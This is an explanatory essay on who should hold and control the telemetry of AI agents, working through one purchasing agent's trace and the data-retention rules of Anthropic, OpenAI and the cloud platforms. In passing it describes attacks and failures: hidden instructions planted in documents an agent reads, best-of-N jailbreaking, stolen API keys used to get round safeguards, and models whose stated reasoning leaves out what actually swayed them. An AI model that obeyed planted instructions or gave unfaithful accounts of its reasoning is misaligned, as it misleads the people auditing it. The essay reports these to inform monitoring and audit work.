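# Who should own the telemetry of AI agents: model providers, framework vendors, security vendors or the companies that deploy them

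## What agent telemetry records and what owning it means

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes a series of actions using tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy goods. A running agent emits telemetry, which is data about its operation, such as which model it called, which tools it used, how long each call took and whether anything failed. Engineers read telemetry to find faults, and security teams search it for attacks. Because an agent may handle the same task differently on two days, developers also run its past telemetry through evaluation tools and use the results to improve the agent. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, a post from the open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, describes this feedback loop.

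Four kinds of organisation can collect these records. The model provider develops or serves the AI model the agent calls. The framework or platform vendor supplies the software that turns a model into an agent, either as a library the customer runs on its own machines or as a hosted service. The security or observability vendor collects and analyses other companies' telemetry to find attacks, faults or costs. The deploying enterprise, or deployer, uses the agent under its own authority.

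One company can fill several of these roles, and what it can record depends on which ones it fills. Microsoft's *Observability*, a guide to its Agent Framework, shows developers how to send their telemetry to Azure Monitor, which is also a Microsoft service. A deployer that runs an openly published model on its own hardware is its own model provider.

### One run of a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent. The framework is a library on the manufacturer's own servers, and the agent calls a model provider's model over the internet. At nine in the morning, a production planner asks the agent to reorder 400 hydraulic valves for delivery before the end of the month. The agent plans the job, queries the contract database and finds a supply contract at 120 euros per valve. It starts a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower task, to check delivery dates with the supplier.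 The total of 48,000 euros is above the agent's spending limit, so it asks the purchasing manager for approval. Once the manager agrees, the agent places the order through a tool connected to the company's purchasing system and emails the supplier.

The model takes in text and returns text, and it "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The orchestration layer is the software that runs the agent's loop. It calls the model, passes on tool calls, starts sub-agents, applies permissions and keeps state. For the contract query, the orchestration layer sends the model the planner's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. The model returns a structured request to call query_contracts with the valve's part number. The layer's code runs the query, then sends the model the conversation so far and the result.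 The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a tool request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, in which the code also runs on the customer's side.

Because every step passes through the orchestration layer, that is the obvious place to record the run. The record of one agent run is a trace, and each timed step in it is a span. With tracing switched on, the purchasing run might leave this trace:

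```
No.  Parent  Span                               Start     Duration
 1   none    invoke_agent purchasing-agent      09:00:00  24 min 52 s
 2   1         chat                             09:00:00  6 s
 3   1         execute_tool query_contracts     09:00:06  1 s
 4   1         chat                             09:00:07  4 s
 5   1         invoke_agent delivery-checker    09:00:11  12 s
 6   5           chat                           09:00:11  3 s
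 7   5           execute_tool check_delivery    09:00:14  5 s
 8   5           chat                           09:00:19  4 s
 9   1         chat                             09:00:23  5 s
10   1         execute_tool request_approval    09:00:28  24 min 10 s
11   1         chat                             09:24:38  3 s
12   1         execute_tool place_order         09:24:41  2 s
13   1         chat                             09:24:43  4 s
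14   1         execute_tool send_email          09:24:47  1 s
15   1         chat                             09:24:48  4 s
```

Each "chat" span is one call to the model. Every span carries its own identifier, its trace's identifier and, if it has one, the identifier of its parent, the span it belongs under. Span 1 has no parent, so by the definition in OpenTelemetry's *Traces* it is the root, which covers the whole run. Spans 6 to 8 have span 5 as their parent, so they are the sub-agent's work. A span can also hold attributes, which are name-value pairs that record details such as the model's name or the amount of text it processed. The times alone show that waiting for the manager took 24 minutes and 10 seconds, while everything else together took 42 seconds.

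The span names follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and its companion document on model and tool calls. The database vendor Greptime (2026) reports that these conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026. A tool span can also carry the identifier of the model's original request, as OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows with a weather query. An engineer can then match what the model requested in span 11 with what the software ran in span 12.

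With default settings, though, span 12 will show the engineer the tool's name, the times and an error code if something broke, but not the supplier, the quantity or the 48,000 euros spent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in, along with the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, because such content can be sensitive and large. Microsoft's framework goes further by leaving all tracing off until the developer turns it on. A separate switch controls whether traces include prompts, responses, arguments and results, and Microsoft advises against using it outside development and testing. A manufacturer that follows this advice will have to look outside its traces to find out what its agent bought. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends putting the content in a separate store with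 its own access controls and leaving only a reference to it on the span.

### Traces and audit logs

Engineers use a trace to find out what the software did. An audit log is kept as evidence of who did what and when, with rules on retention and alteration. For the purchasing run, it would record, for example, that at 09:24:38 the purchasing manager, logged in under her own name, approved one order for 400 valves at 48,000 euros, and that at 09:24:43 the purchasing system accepted an order under that approval. A company can build an audit log partly from traces, but traces have gaps that are unacceptable in an audit log. Engineers often keep only a sample of traces. AI Engineer's *Observability*, a reference guide for developers, lists several ways spans also go missing by accident, such as when the queue that holds them for export fills up. An audit log needs rules against such losses, and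 often a tamper-evident design, in which cryptographic checks reveal later changes.

The two also differ in what they record about authority. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that OpenTelemetry's fields for an agent's name, identifier and version identify which software ran, but not who authorised it to act or within what limits. The standard list of operations includes model calls, retrieval and tool execution, but not approval. In the trace above, request_approval appears only because the manufacturer built it as a tool. If the manager had clicked a button in another program, the trace would show an unexplained 24-minute pause.

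Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how much such omissions matter. They put 240 multi-step agent runs through an orchestration layer, which they call a "harness", and planted a fault in half of them. In some runs the agent read a document with hidden instructions. In others the software dropped one of the user's conditions when it summarised a long conversation, or an old approval came back into force after the agent had rolled back its work. At the manufacturer, the last fault could occur if the order tool failed and the agent started again, so that one approval covered two orders of 48,000 euros each.

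Shah and Kathrotia could identify the step that caused the fault in 10.8% of the faulty runs from ordinary OpenTelemetry spans, in 16.7% from a log of tool calls alone, and in 98.3% from fuller records that also held approvals, the number of times each approval had been used, the origin of every piece of text and what each summary had left out. Ordinary spans also led to false alarms in 35% of the harmless runs, because a checker with no record of the approval cannot tell a permitted order from a forbidden one. The 98.3% figure probably overstates how well the fuller records would do on faults nobody thought of, since the two researchers both chose the faults and designed the records that catch them. Their choice of faults also lowers the score of ordinary spans, because many of the faults involve information that those spans don't record. But ordinary spans lack approvals regardless of which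 faults are tested.

### Who sees which step

The table below covers the purchasing run as described, with the framework running as a library on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer's own code running the tools, and all telemetry settings at their defaults. "Receives" means that the party gets the data when the agent runs normally, so it can record them; how long it keeps them depends on its terms. "Records" means that one of the party's business systems records the step as part of its normal work, as a purchasing system does with orders. "If configured" means that someone has to turn on recording and, if the party is an outside vendor, also send it the data.

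| Step | Model provider | Framework vendor | Security or observability vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's request and the agent's instructions | Receives | If configured | If configured | If configured |
| Tool calls that the model requests | Receives | If configured | If configured | If configured |
| Model's raw reasoning | Receives (its own servers generate it) | Never | Never | Never; a summary if configured |
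| Running the contract query | Never; receives the result | If configured | If configured | If configured |
| Link between agent and sub-agent | Never as a span; receives both agents' model calls | If configured | If configured | If configured |
| Inner workings of the supplier's delivery system | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Manager's approval | Never; receives the answer passed back | If configured | If configured | Records |
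| Order entered in the purchasing system | Never; receives the reported result | If configured | If configured | Records |
| Email leaving the mail server | Never; receives the text | If configured | If configured | Records |

By default, therefore, the model provider receives more of the conversation than the deployer's own trace contains. The deployer can record the rest by adding a few lines of configuration, since the data are already on its servers. The provider has no similar way to get the data in the rows where its entry is "never".

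Those rows follow from how tools work. AI Engineer separates four things that people tend to treat as one when they say an agent "placed an order": the call the model proposed, the check that the call was valid and permitted, the execution, and the effect in the target system. A model provider sees the first directly. At span 11, the model returns a request from the provider's servers to call place_order with 400 valves and a price. The permission check and the execution happen at the manufacturer. Anthropic receives a description of a customer's tool and the result the customer sends back, but never the tool's code. Suppose a bug in that code treats 400 as the number of boxes, each containing ten valves. The purchasing system orders 4,000 valves, the tool returns "order accepted", and everything the provider holds is consistent with an order for 400.

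The provider gets the result only if the orchestration layer includes it in the next model call. If the run had stopped right after the email, without span 15, the provider would have a request to send an email but no record of whether it was sent. If the purchasing system does not reply in time, the tool reports a timeout, but the order may have gone through, and only the purchasing system's records can show whether it did. The deployer's records are also limited, since its mail server can show that the email left but not that the supplier read it.

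Who can observe a tool's work directly depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution. If the purchasing agent used the provider's web search to look up the supplier's credit rating, the provider would run the search, read the pages and perhaps search again before the manufacturer received anything, although the response does list the tool calls and their results.

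The framework vendor's column also depends on where the software runs. OpenTelemetry distinguishes agents that run inside the customer's own process, such as those built with LangChain and CrewAI, from agents that run as a remote service, such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents. For remote agents, the orchestration layer runs on the vendor's machines, so the planner's request, the requested tool calls and the link to the sub-agent all pass through them, and the column's entries for these items change from "if configured" to "receives".

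A security or observability vendor can observe an agent's run only if the deployer exports telemetry to it or installs a gateway, which is a relay that records and restricts model and tool calls in one place. A vendor that relies on a gateway has no record of calls that bypass it.

The sub-agent asks the supplier's server for delivery dates, but what happens on that server belongs to the supplier, so its row has "never" in every column. A trace can continue into another company's systems only if that company's server picks up the trace identifier and sends back its own spans. AI Engineer describes a demonstration in which this worked with a server under the same control as the client, while a third party's server would have stayed opaque. The deployer similarly can't see what happens on the model provider's servers. OpenTelemetry warns that even the provider named on a span is the recording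 software's best guess, because some services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

### The model's reasoning

When the manager asks why the agent chose this supplier, the model's reasoning would be the most interesting evidence. Current models work through a problem in text before they answer and again between tool calls. In the purchasing run, this text might show the model comparing two contracts or overlooking one, but the large commercial providers do not hand it over.

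Anthropic gives customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and a different model writes the summary. The newest models return an empty field by default, but customers can turn summaries on. Customers can also request progress updates, which are short notes that some models write between tool calls for the person watching, but these also arrive as summaries. OpenAI also keeps raw reasoning out of its programming interface and supplies a summary only on request. It does report how much reasoning text the model produced, because the customer pays for it. The manufacturer's trace could therefore record that the model wrote 3,000 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning before placing the order, but include none of that text.

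OpenAI and Anthropic both say they restrict reasoning text partly to protect their models. The text is valuable for distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output. OpenAI lists its rules on when customers can reuse reasoning among its safeguards against distillation, and Anthropic links its own rules to distillation-related abuse. Anthropic also cites privacy, because reasoning can contain private information and encryption keeps a leaked transcript from exposing it. Customers may not be able to get around the restrictions by asking a model to repeat its reasoning in its answer, since several of Anthropic's recent models may refuse.

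Anthropic gives the customer the full text of the model's reasoning in an encrypted form that the customer cannot read. Each block of reasoning includes a field with this encrypted text. The orchestration layer has to send the field back unchanged with the tool results, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue its reasoning. On the latest models, Anthropic accepts a block only from the account that created it or a linked one. McCanna, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, looked for the model's reasoning in the session logs on his own disk and found a 600-character signature with no text. He advises others to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

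Openly published models can give full access to their reasoning. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for others to run, does this. A manufacturer that wants the complete text can therefore have it if it accepts the models available on those terms and is willing to run one or pay a host that passes the text on.

The deployer loses less than it may seem by not having the full reasoning, because nobody should treat it as a reliable account of why the model did something. AI Engineer points to experiments in which models gave reasons for an answer but left out the part of the input that had swayed them. To find out whether a particular clause in the contract changed the choice of supplier, someone has to run the case again without the clause. The reasoning can still help an investigation, though. If it mentioned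 an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page, that would be a strong lead, which the model provider could follow but the deployer could miss with only a summary or an empty field.

### Ownership as a set of rights

A contract clause between the manufacturer and a vendor stating that the customer owns its data leaves several questions open. It does not establish which of the companies holding a trace may search their copies, how long they may keep them, or who has to produce the trace when the supplier disputes the order. Ownership settles most practical questions about a physical object such as a lathe because only one party can have it at a time, whereas four companies can hold copies of a trace at once. Since the questions about a trace have separate answers, it helps to consider each of the rights and duties that make up ownership separately.

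| Right or duty | In the purchasing run |
|---|---|
| Capture | Decide whether anything writes down the quantity and price, and switch the recording on |
| Store | Keep the trace on one's own disks or in one's own cloud account |
| Hold the keys | Control the encryption keys, and so decide who can turn the stored trace into readable text |
| Read | Open the run and see that the agent ordered 400 valves |
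| Analyse | Run software over this trace and thousands of others, to detect fraud, tune the agent or train a model |
| Set retention | Choose whether the trace lasts thirty days or ten years, within any period that the law prescribes |
| Delete | Erase the trace, including backups and the copies that others hold |
| Disclose | Give the trace to the supplier, an insurer, a regulator or a court |
| Answer for the record | Explain its gaps and errors, and bear the consequences if it is wrong or missing |

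Whoever stores a record usually has custody of it, meaning physical and administrative control. Custody does not always let the holder read the record, as the encrypted reasoning shows. The manufacturer has the block on its own disk and can copy it, back it up or delete it, but cannot read it because Anthropic holds the key. Under a zero data retention arrangement, the model provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request, so OpenAI returns the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. The customer stores it and sends it back with later calls, but only OpenAI can use it.

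In the reverse arrangement, a vendor stores a deployer's traces under a customer-managed key, an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw. The vendor has custody, but can read and analyse the traces only while the customer allows it. Withdrawing the key protects their content but also stops the vendor from searching them for attacks. OpenTelemetry's separate content store allows another split, in which an observability vendor receives the times, names and errors of all fifteen spans while the manufacturer keeps the planner's request and the order details. The vendor can then report that place_order has become slow, but not that the agent has started to overpay.

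Some of these rights depend on others. Data must be captured before anyone can read, keep or disclose it. A decision not to record the price at 09:24 is usually final, whereas a retention period can still be changed the following week. Deletion depends on knowing where the copies are. If the manufacturer erases its own trace, the provider's copy of the same prompts remains, unless the contract gives the manufacturer rights over that copy too. Permission to read a single trace is also separate from permission to analyse many. A manufacturer might let its framework vendor open one failed run to fix a bug, but object strongly if the vendor used all the manufacturer's runs to learn what it pays for valves.

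The duty to answer for the record is the hardest to transfer. When the supplier delivers 4,000 valves, it invoices the manufacturer for 480,000 euros, whoever stored the trace. A good trace would show that the fault lay in the tool's code and not in the model's request, but Shah and Kathrotia distinguish finding the technical cause of a failure from deciding who is responsible for it in law or within an organisation. A company can therefore end up answering for a run whose records are partly held by others, some of them in a form it cannot open. To avoid this, it has to agree the other eight rights with its vendors before the agent runs, while they still want the contract.

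## The case for model providers

In the purchasing run, the agent and its sub-agent called the model eight times. The model provider received all eight calls, and would have received them with any framework, even with tracing switched off.

The provider is also best placed to learn how its model fails. It has the model's raw reasoning, which customers never get, and it knows when there was an intervention by its safety classifiers (programs that score prompts and answers for signs of misuse). If a new version of the model started dropping digits from long part numbers, the manufacturer would notice one strange order, while the provider could find the same error at a hundred companies.

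Providers argue mainly that they need telemetry to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A classifier that judges each attempt in isolation has to be right hundreds of times, but if it has a record of earlier requests, it only has to detect the repetition. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports similar reasoning from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. She described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation alone could come from the company's own security staff.

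Stolen credentials may be the providers' best example. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse that involved credentials taken from the company's business customers. Someone who steals the manufacturer's API key, the secret code that identifies it to the provider, can call the model from any computer. Those calls don't pass through the manufacturer's orchestration layer, so its traces would look normal, and the manufacturer might first learn of the theft from its bill.

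These examples are a good reason to analyse requests together and over time, but they don't show that the provider has to hold readable copies while doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic came to disagree about whether it does.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the condition that prompts and outputs are retained for 30 days on every platform. The same condition applies to later models that Anthropic designates as similarly capable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only approved partners can use it.

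The rule changed nothing for consumers and business customers on standard terms, whose data was already retained. It affected organisations with zero data retention, whether they called the model directly, used the coding agent Claude Code under an enterprise plan, or bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Their negotiated zero-retention agreements no longer covered traffic they sent to the new models, and they could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

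The customer had to turn on retention before it could call the new models, but it could limit retention to one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. The manufacturer could therefore leave its purchasing agent on an older model, or move it to Fable 5 and accept that its contract price of 120 euros per valve would be stored for a month.

Anthropic also limited who can read the data. By default, no employee can open a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Their tools block export and download, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged content can be kept for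 up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

### Who held the data on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

Customers who bought Claude through a cloud company had trouble finding out who would hold their data. Amazon's Bedrock service runs models from several developers and had previously not shared prompts and outputs with them. When Fable 5 launched, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, told customers that they had to turn on a setting called provider_data_share to use it, and that their data would then leave AWS's security boundary. But Anthropic told the same customers that retained data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the data in place on Amazon's storage, but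 neither company had put that in writing.

Farris also objected to how easily a company could give up its zero-retention status. One call to Bedrock changed the setting for a whole account, and anyone with a suitable key could make that call before the security team knew the setting existed. The change went into a different log stream from the rest of Bedrock's activity, so existing alarms could miss it.

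Amazon later changed the arrangement. For Fable 5.1, which reached Bedrock at the start of September, AWS required a new setting under which Amazon keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its own staff do any human review. AWS's *Data retention* now applies this setting to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 as well, and lists the old sharing setting as legacy. AWS says it does not currently share customers' content with model providers.

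Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for these models and keeps them for up to 30 days in the customer's chosen region. Authorised Google employees may read flagged ones. Customer-managed keys do not protect these logs. Google also requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic, although Anthropic's guidance is that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

On Microsoft's Foundry service, a customer with zero retention needs a separate Azure subscription for the new models. *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question on a Microsoft forum, cites company documentation from before the rule. According to that documentation, Anthropic processes the prompts and runs Claude on infrastructure that it manages. Different companies could therefore hold a customer's prompts for the same model under the same retention rule, depending on where the customer bought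 it.

### How customers reacted

Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, was also among the first users to object. On 10 June Reuters reported, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms. The company was worried about customer data and confidential information. If Anthropic's systems flagged a prompt, a rival's investigators could read material from inside Microsoft.

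For regulated companies, the problem was often a missing contract. In InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), a German user calls the data-sharing rule a deal breaker. A healthcare user asks how to get the agreement that US law requires before sharing patient data. That user had signed one with Amazon but had none with Anthropic covering use through Bedrock. Companies that had listed Amazon as their data processor would also have had to add Anthropic, amend agreements with their own customers and review their legal basis for each use.

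Anthropic's launch page carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company, which are preserved in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic chose those quotations, and neither company kept to provider-held data as its only option. By August Databricks was reportedly testing OpenAI's alternative, and Stripe later endorsed an Anthropic scheme that would leave the logs in Stripe's own cloud account.

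The rule had little traffic to act on at first because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June, after a US export control order (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Fable 5 was back by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that mandatory retention would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and would pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. The unpopularity was already evident, since Microsoft had restricted Fable 5 two months earlier. The competitive risk appeared within about a week, when OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across several interactions without giving OpenAI's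 staff access to the content. OpenAI criticised mandatory retention without naming Anthropic, and the Wall Street Journal read the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and offered eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from banks, healthcare providers and law firms. Its headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as of November, still sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention. The zero-retention exception covers eligible customers'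 internal business applications and certain products built on Claude, and Anthropic can withdraw it. On Bedrock, the exception runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

### What providers hand back

Customers can retrieve some of the data a provider holds. OpenAI's Compliance Platform gives companies and universities on its Enterprise and Edu plans access to records from their ChatGPT workspaces. Its main component, the Compliance Logs Platform, is an append-only feed, meaning OpenAI adds new events but does not change earlier ones. Customers can load the feed into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers security logs and makes them searchable, or into tools that collect evidence for lawsuits.

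The Compliance Logs Platform keeps data for only 30 days. A company that wants a longer history has to download the logs continuously and store them itself. If an employee discussed a supplier's contract in ChatGPT in March and the supplier sued in June, the company would have the conversation log only if it had set up the download beforehand. Customers also have to keep up with the provider's changes. When OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026, it gave them until 5 June to move their integrations off the old one.

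Anthropic offers a similar service. Its *Compliance API* describes an Activity Feed that records events, such as a user creating a chat, along with the user's email and network addresses. Enterprise customers can also retrieve or delete chats, files and projects. A company that uses only the Claude Console, where developers manage their calls to the model, gets the Activity Feed but no content. The manufacturer's purchasing agent works through such calls, so Anthropic would not return the agent's prompts through this interface.

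In August 2026, Anthropic extended its Compliance API to its agents Claude Code and Cowork, which handles general office work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a transcript of each session, stored on Anthropic's servers, that includes prompts, responses, the content of tool calls, timestamps and the user's verified identity. OpenTelemetry's standard agent fields don't include that identity, though it doesn't show whether anyone approved the agent's actions.

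The extension is in beta for Claude Enterprise customers. It excludes Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through Anthropic's developer platform, and all sessions run on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

### A record of who at Anthropic looked

Anthropic also offers eligible customers, on request, a record of its staff's access to their data, as described in its *Access Transparency*. Suppose the manufacturer has this service and a classifier flags one of the purchasing agent's messages on a Friday.

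1. The manufacturer receives no event for the flag. Access Transparency covers human access, not the classifiers and other automated systems that process customers' content all the time.
2. At four that afternoon, a reviewer at Anthropic opens the message. The internal tool that displays it generates an event.
3. The event includes the time, the reviewer's department, the message's identifier and a reason code. There are two codes, one for a safety or usage-policy investigation and one for an incident affecting the customer. The reviewer's name is left out.
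4. The event appears in the manufacturer's Activity Feed within two business days, so possibly not until Tuesday afternoon.
5. The manufacturer matches the identifier against its own logs to find out which request the reviewer read. This works only if its software saved the identifier that came with the model's response.

If the reviewer decides that Anthropic must keep the message beyond the normal period, the manufacturer gets a second event. If the customer uses its own encryption key, Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved message so that it no longer depends on that key, and the customer cannot end the investigation by withdrawing it. An empty feed means that nobody at Anthropic has viewed the covered content, but automated systems may still have analysed all of it.

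Put side by side, Anthropic's two services have a curious gap between them:

| How the company uses Claude | Can it retrieve content through the Compliance API? | Does it get an event when Anthropic's staff view content? |
|---|---|---|
| Chats on an enterprise plan | Yes | No |
| Cowork on an enterprise plan | Yes, in beta | No |
| Its own agent, calling Anthropic directly | No, only the Activity Feed | Yes, if eligible and enabled |
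| Claude Code with an API key | No | Yes, if eligible and enabled |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | No | No; the cloud company's own controls apply |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | No | No |

None of the customers in the table can both get their content back from Anthropic and find out who has read it. Those who can find out who has read it have to rely on their own copies of the content. Companies that serve Claude to their own users through a platform cannot enable Access Transparency.

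### Conflicts of interest and blind spots

A provider that holds the best records of its model's failures also has the most to lose from them. Anthropic's original safeguards for Fable 5 show how this can affect a customer. The Decoder reported that when someone asked for help building a frontier language model, Anthropic could, instead of blocking the request, alter the prompt or adjust the model to make the answer less useful, without telling the user. A deployer's trace would have recorded the original prompt and the poor answer, but not Anthropic's intervention. After developers objected, Anthropic conceded that it had made the wrong trade-off and moved towards a visible switch to an older model, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*.

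Anthropic sometimes publishes evidence against itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a report in which the company disclosed gaps in its own safeguards and raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". The same report weakens the claim that providers are well placed to catch misuse. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it on the day it found out, but it had needed an outside tip to find out, even though it received every call.

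Usage data also has commercial value. Millions of coding sessions would show what companies are building. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. OpenAI likewise excludes business data from training unless the customer opts in. Forrester reports that Anthropic also rules out every use except safety for data kept under the 30-day rule. Either company would lose many contracts if it broke these commitments, but customers can't check from outside whether a provider is keeping them.

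The history of the rule suggests that Anthropic had reasons beyond collecting data. Customers with zero-retention contracts are the most likely to leave over retention, and Anthropic expected to lose business. But in August it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", and within weeks it was offering selected customers zero retention before the replacement system was ready. Anthropic can argue that internal use by known companies carries less risk and that its real-time classifiers still check every request. But one of its own reasons for retention was stolen business credentials, and a known company's key can be stolen too. The exception looks more like a response to lost sales than to new evidence about risk. The misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) published in September are not conclusive, since they involved its Haiku, Sonnet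 and Opus models, which the rule does not cover.

Access logs and customer keys let customers partly check how Anthropic accesses their data, rather than rely only on its promises. Anthropic's own tools generate the access events, so a customer has to trust that those tools miss nothing. Key-use logs are more independent because the customer's cloud service keeps them. But Anthropic's systems hold keys in memory for short periods, so one log entry may cover several reads. The logs could therefore confirm that Anthropic was using the customer's key, but not how often someone opened a message.

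Even an honest provider would hold only part of the telemetry from many runs. If the manufacturer's sub-agent used another company's model, one provider would receive six of the eight calls and the other two, so neither could reconstruct the whole run.

A provider also does not see every call to its own model when another company serves that model. Amazon has stopped sharing Bedrock content, so an attacker who used Claude both through Bedrock and directly from Anthropic would leave part of the pattern with each company. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of logs themselves.

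## The case for agent framework and platform vendors

The orchestration layer handles the whole purchasing run, even when two model providers each receive only part of it. It makes all eight model calls, starts the sub-agent, checks the spending limit, waits for the purchasing manager's approval and runs the tools. Its operator can therefore record the plan, the hand-off to the sub-agent, the approval and the order in one sequence, whichever models the agent calls.

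Suppose a call to place_order times out and the orchestration layer retries it. The model requested one order, so the model provider's data contain one request. The purchasing system may contain two orders for 400 valves, with nothing to connect them. Only the orchestration layer records both attempts and the timeout between them.

Blocked actions leave little trace outside the orchestration layer. If an agent requests an order above its limit and the orchestration layer refuses to run the tool, nothing reaches the purchasing system, and the model provider receives only the error message returned to the model. An auditor who wants to know how often the agent tries to overspend needs the orchestration layer's record of refusals.

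Shah and Kathrotia's experiment also supports the case for framework and platform vendors, since an orchestration layer normally handles the approvals and summaries included in the experiment's fuller records.

This is a strong case for recording at the orchestration layer, but a weaker one for giving the records to the company that wrote the software, which may never receive any data from it.

### Libraries, hosted runtimes and gateways

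Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source library, and a manufacturer can install it on its own servers without sending Microsoft any traces. The Python version doesn't include an exporter, the component that sends telemetry to its destination, so a developer who turns on tracing also has to choose an exporter. The traces can go to a dashboard on the developer's own computer, to the tracing service Langfuse, or to any other system that accepts OpenTelemetry's format.

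A developer with a project in Foundry, Microsoft's hosted AI platform, can call a single function that looks up the project's connection details and sends the traces to Azure Monitor. Microsoft then stores them in the manufacturer's Azure account. The framework is the same with or without this call, so one line of configuration determines whether the framework's maker has custody of the records.

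Framework makers have an advantage in writing instrumentation, the code that emits telemetry. An outsider has to find places in the framework to attach that code, match the framework's operations to standard names, test the result and repeat the work when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as a substantial engineering effort for each framework, and OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of it. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Groves, an engineer at the observability vendor Datadog, treats many third-party packages as a workaround for frameworks that shipped without telemetry. Several frameworks now emit their own, and a customer that leaves the third-party package in place may get every span twice.

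Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is a hosted runtime, so Amazon runs the agent's software on its own machines. Amazon builds the instrumentation into the runtime, so the customer doesn't have to add any. Telemetry goes to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, in the customer's account. It covers the order of the agent's steps, the name and duration of each tool call, errors and token counts. It works with models from any provider. Whether it includes prompts and responses depends on the framework the agent uses.

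For the full text of model calls, AWS offers a separate log, which the customer has to turn on for its whole account. This log and the agent's trace complement each other rather awkwardly:

| Question about the purchasing run | Log of model calls | Agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the model receive and return? | Yes | Depends on the framework |
| Under which Amazon identity did the software call the model? | Yes | No |
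| Which tools ran, in what order, and did they succeed? | No | Yes |
| Does it cover a sub-agent that uses a model outside Bedrock? | No | Yes |

The log of model calls also lacks the trace identifier, so an investigator has to match it to the trace some other way, such as by time. The log records identity as a role that Amazon's systems assign to software, so if every planner's request runs under the same role, it can't show which planner asked for the valves. Amazon's runtime thus makes most of the evidence available in one customer account, but someone still has to turn on half of it and connect it to the rest.

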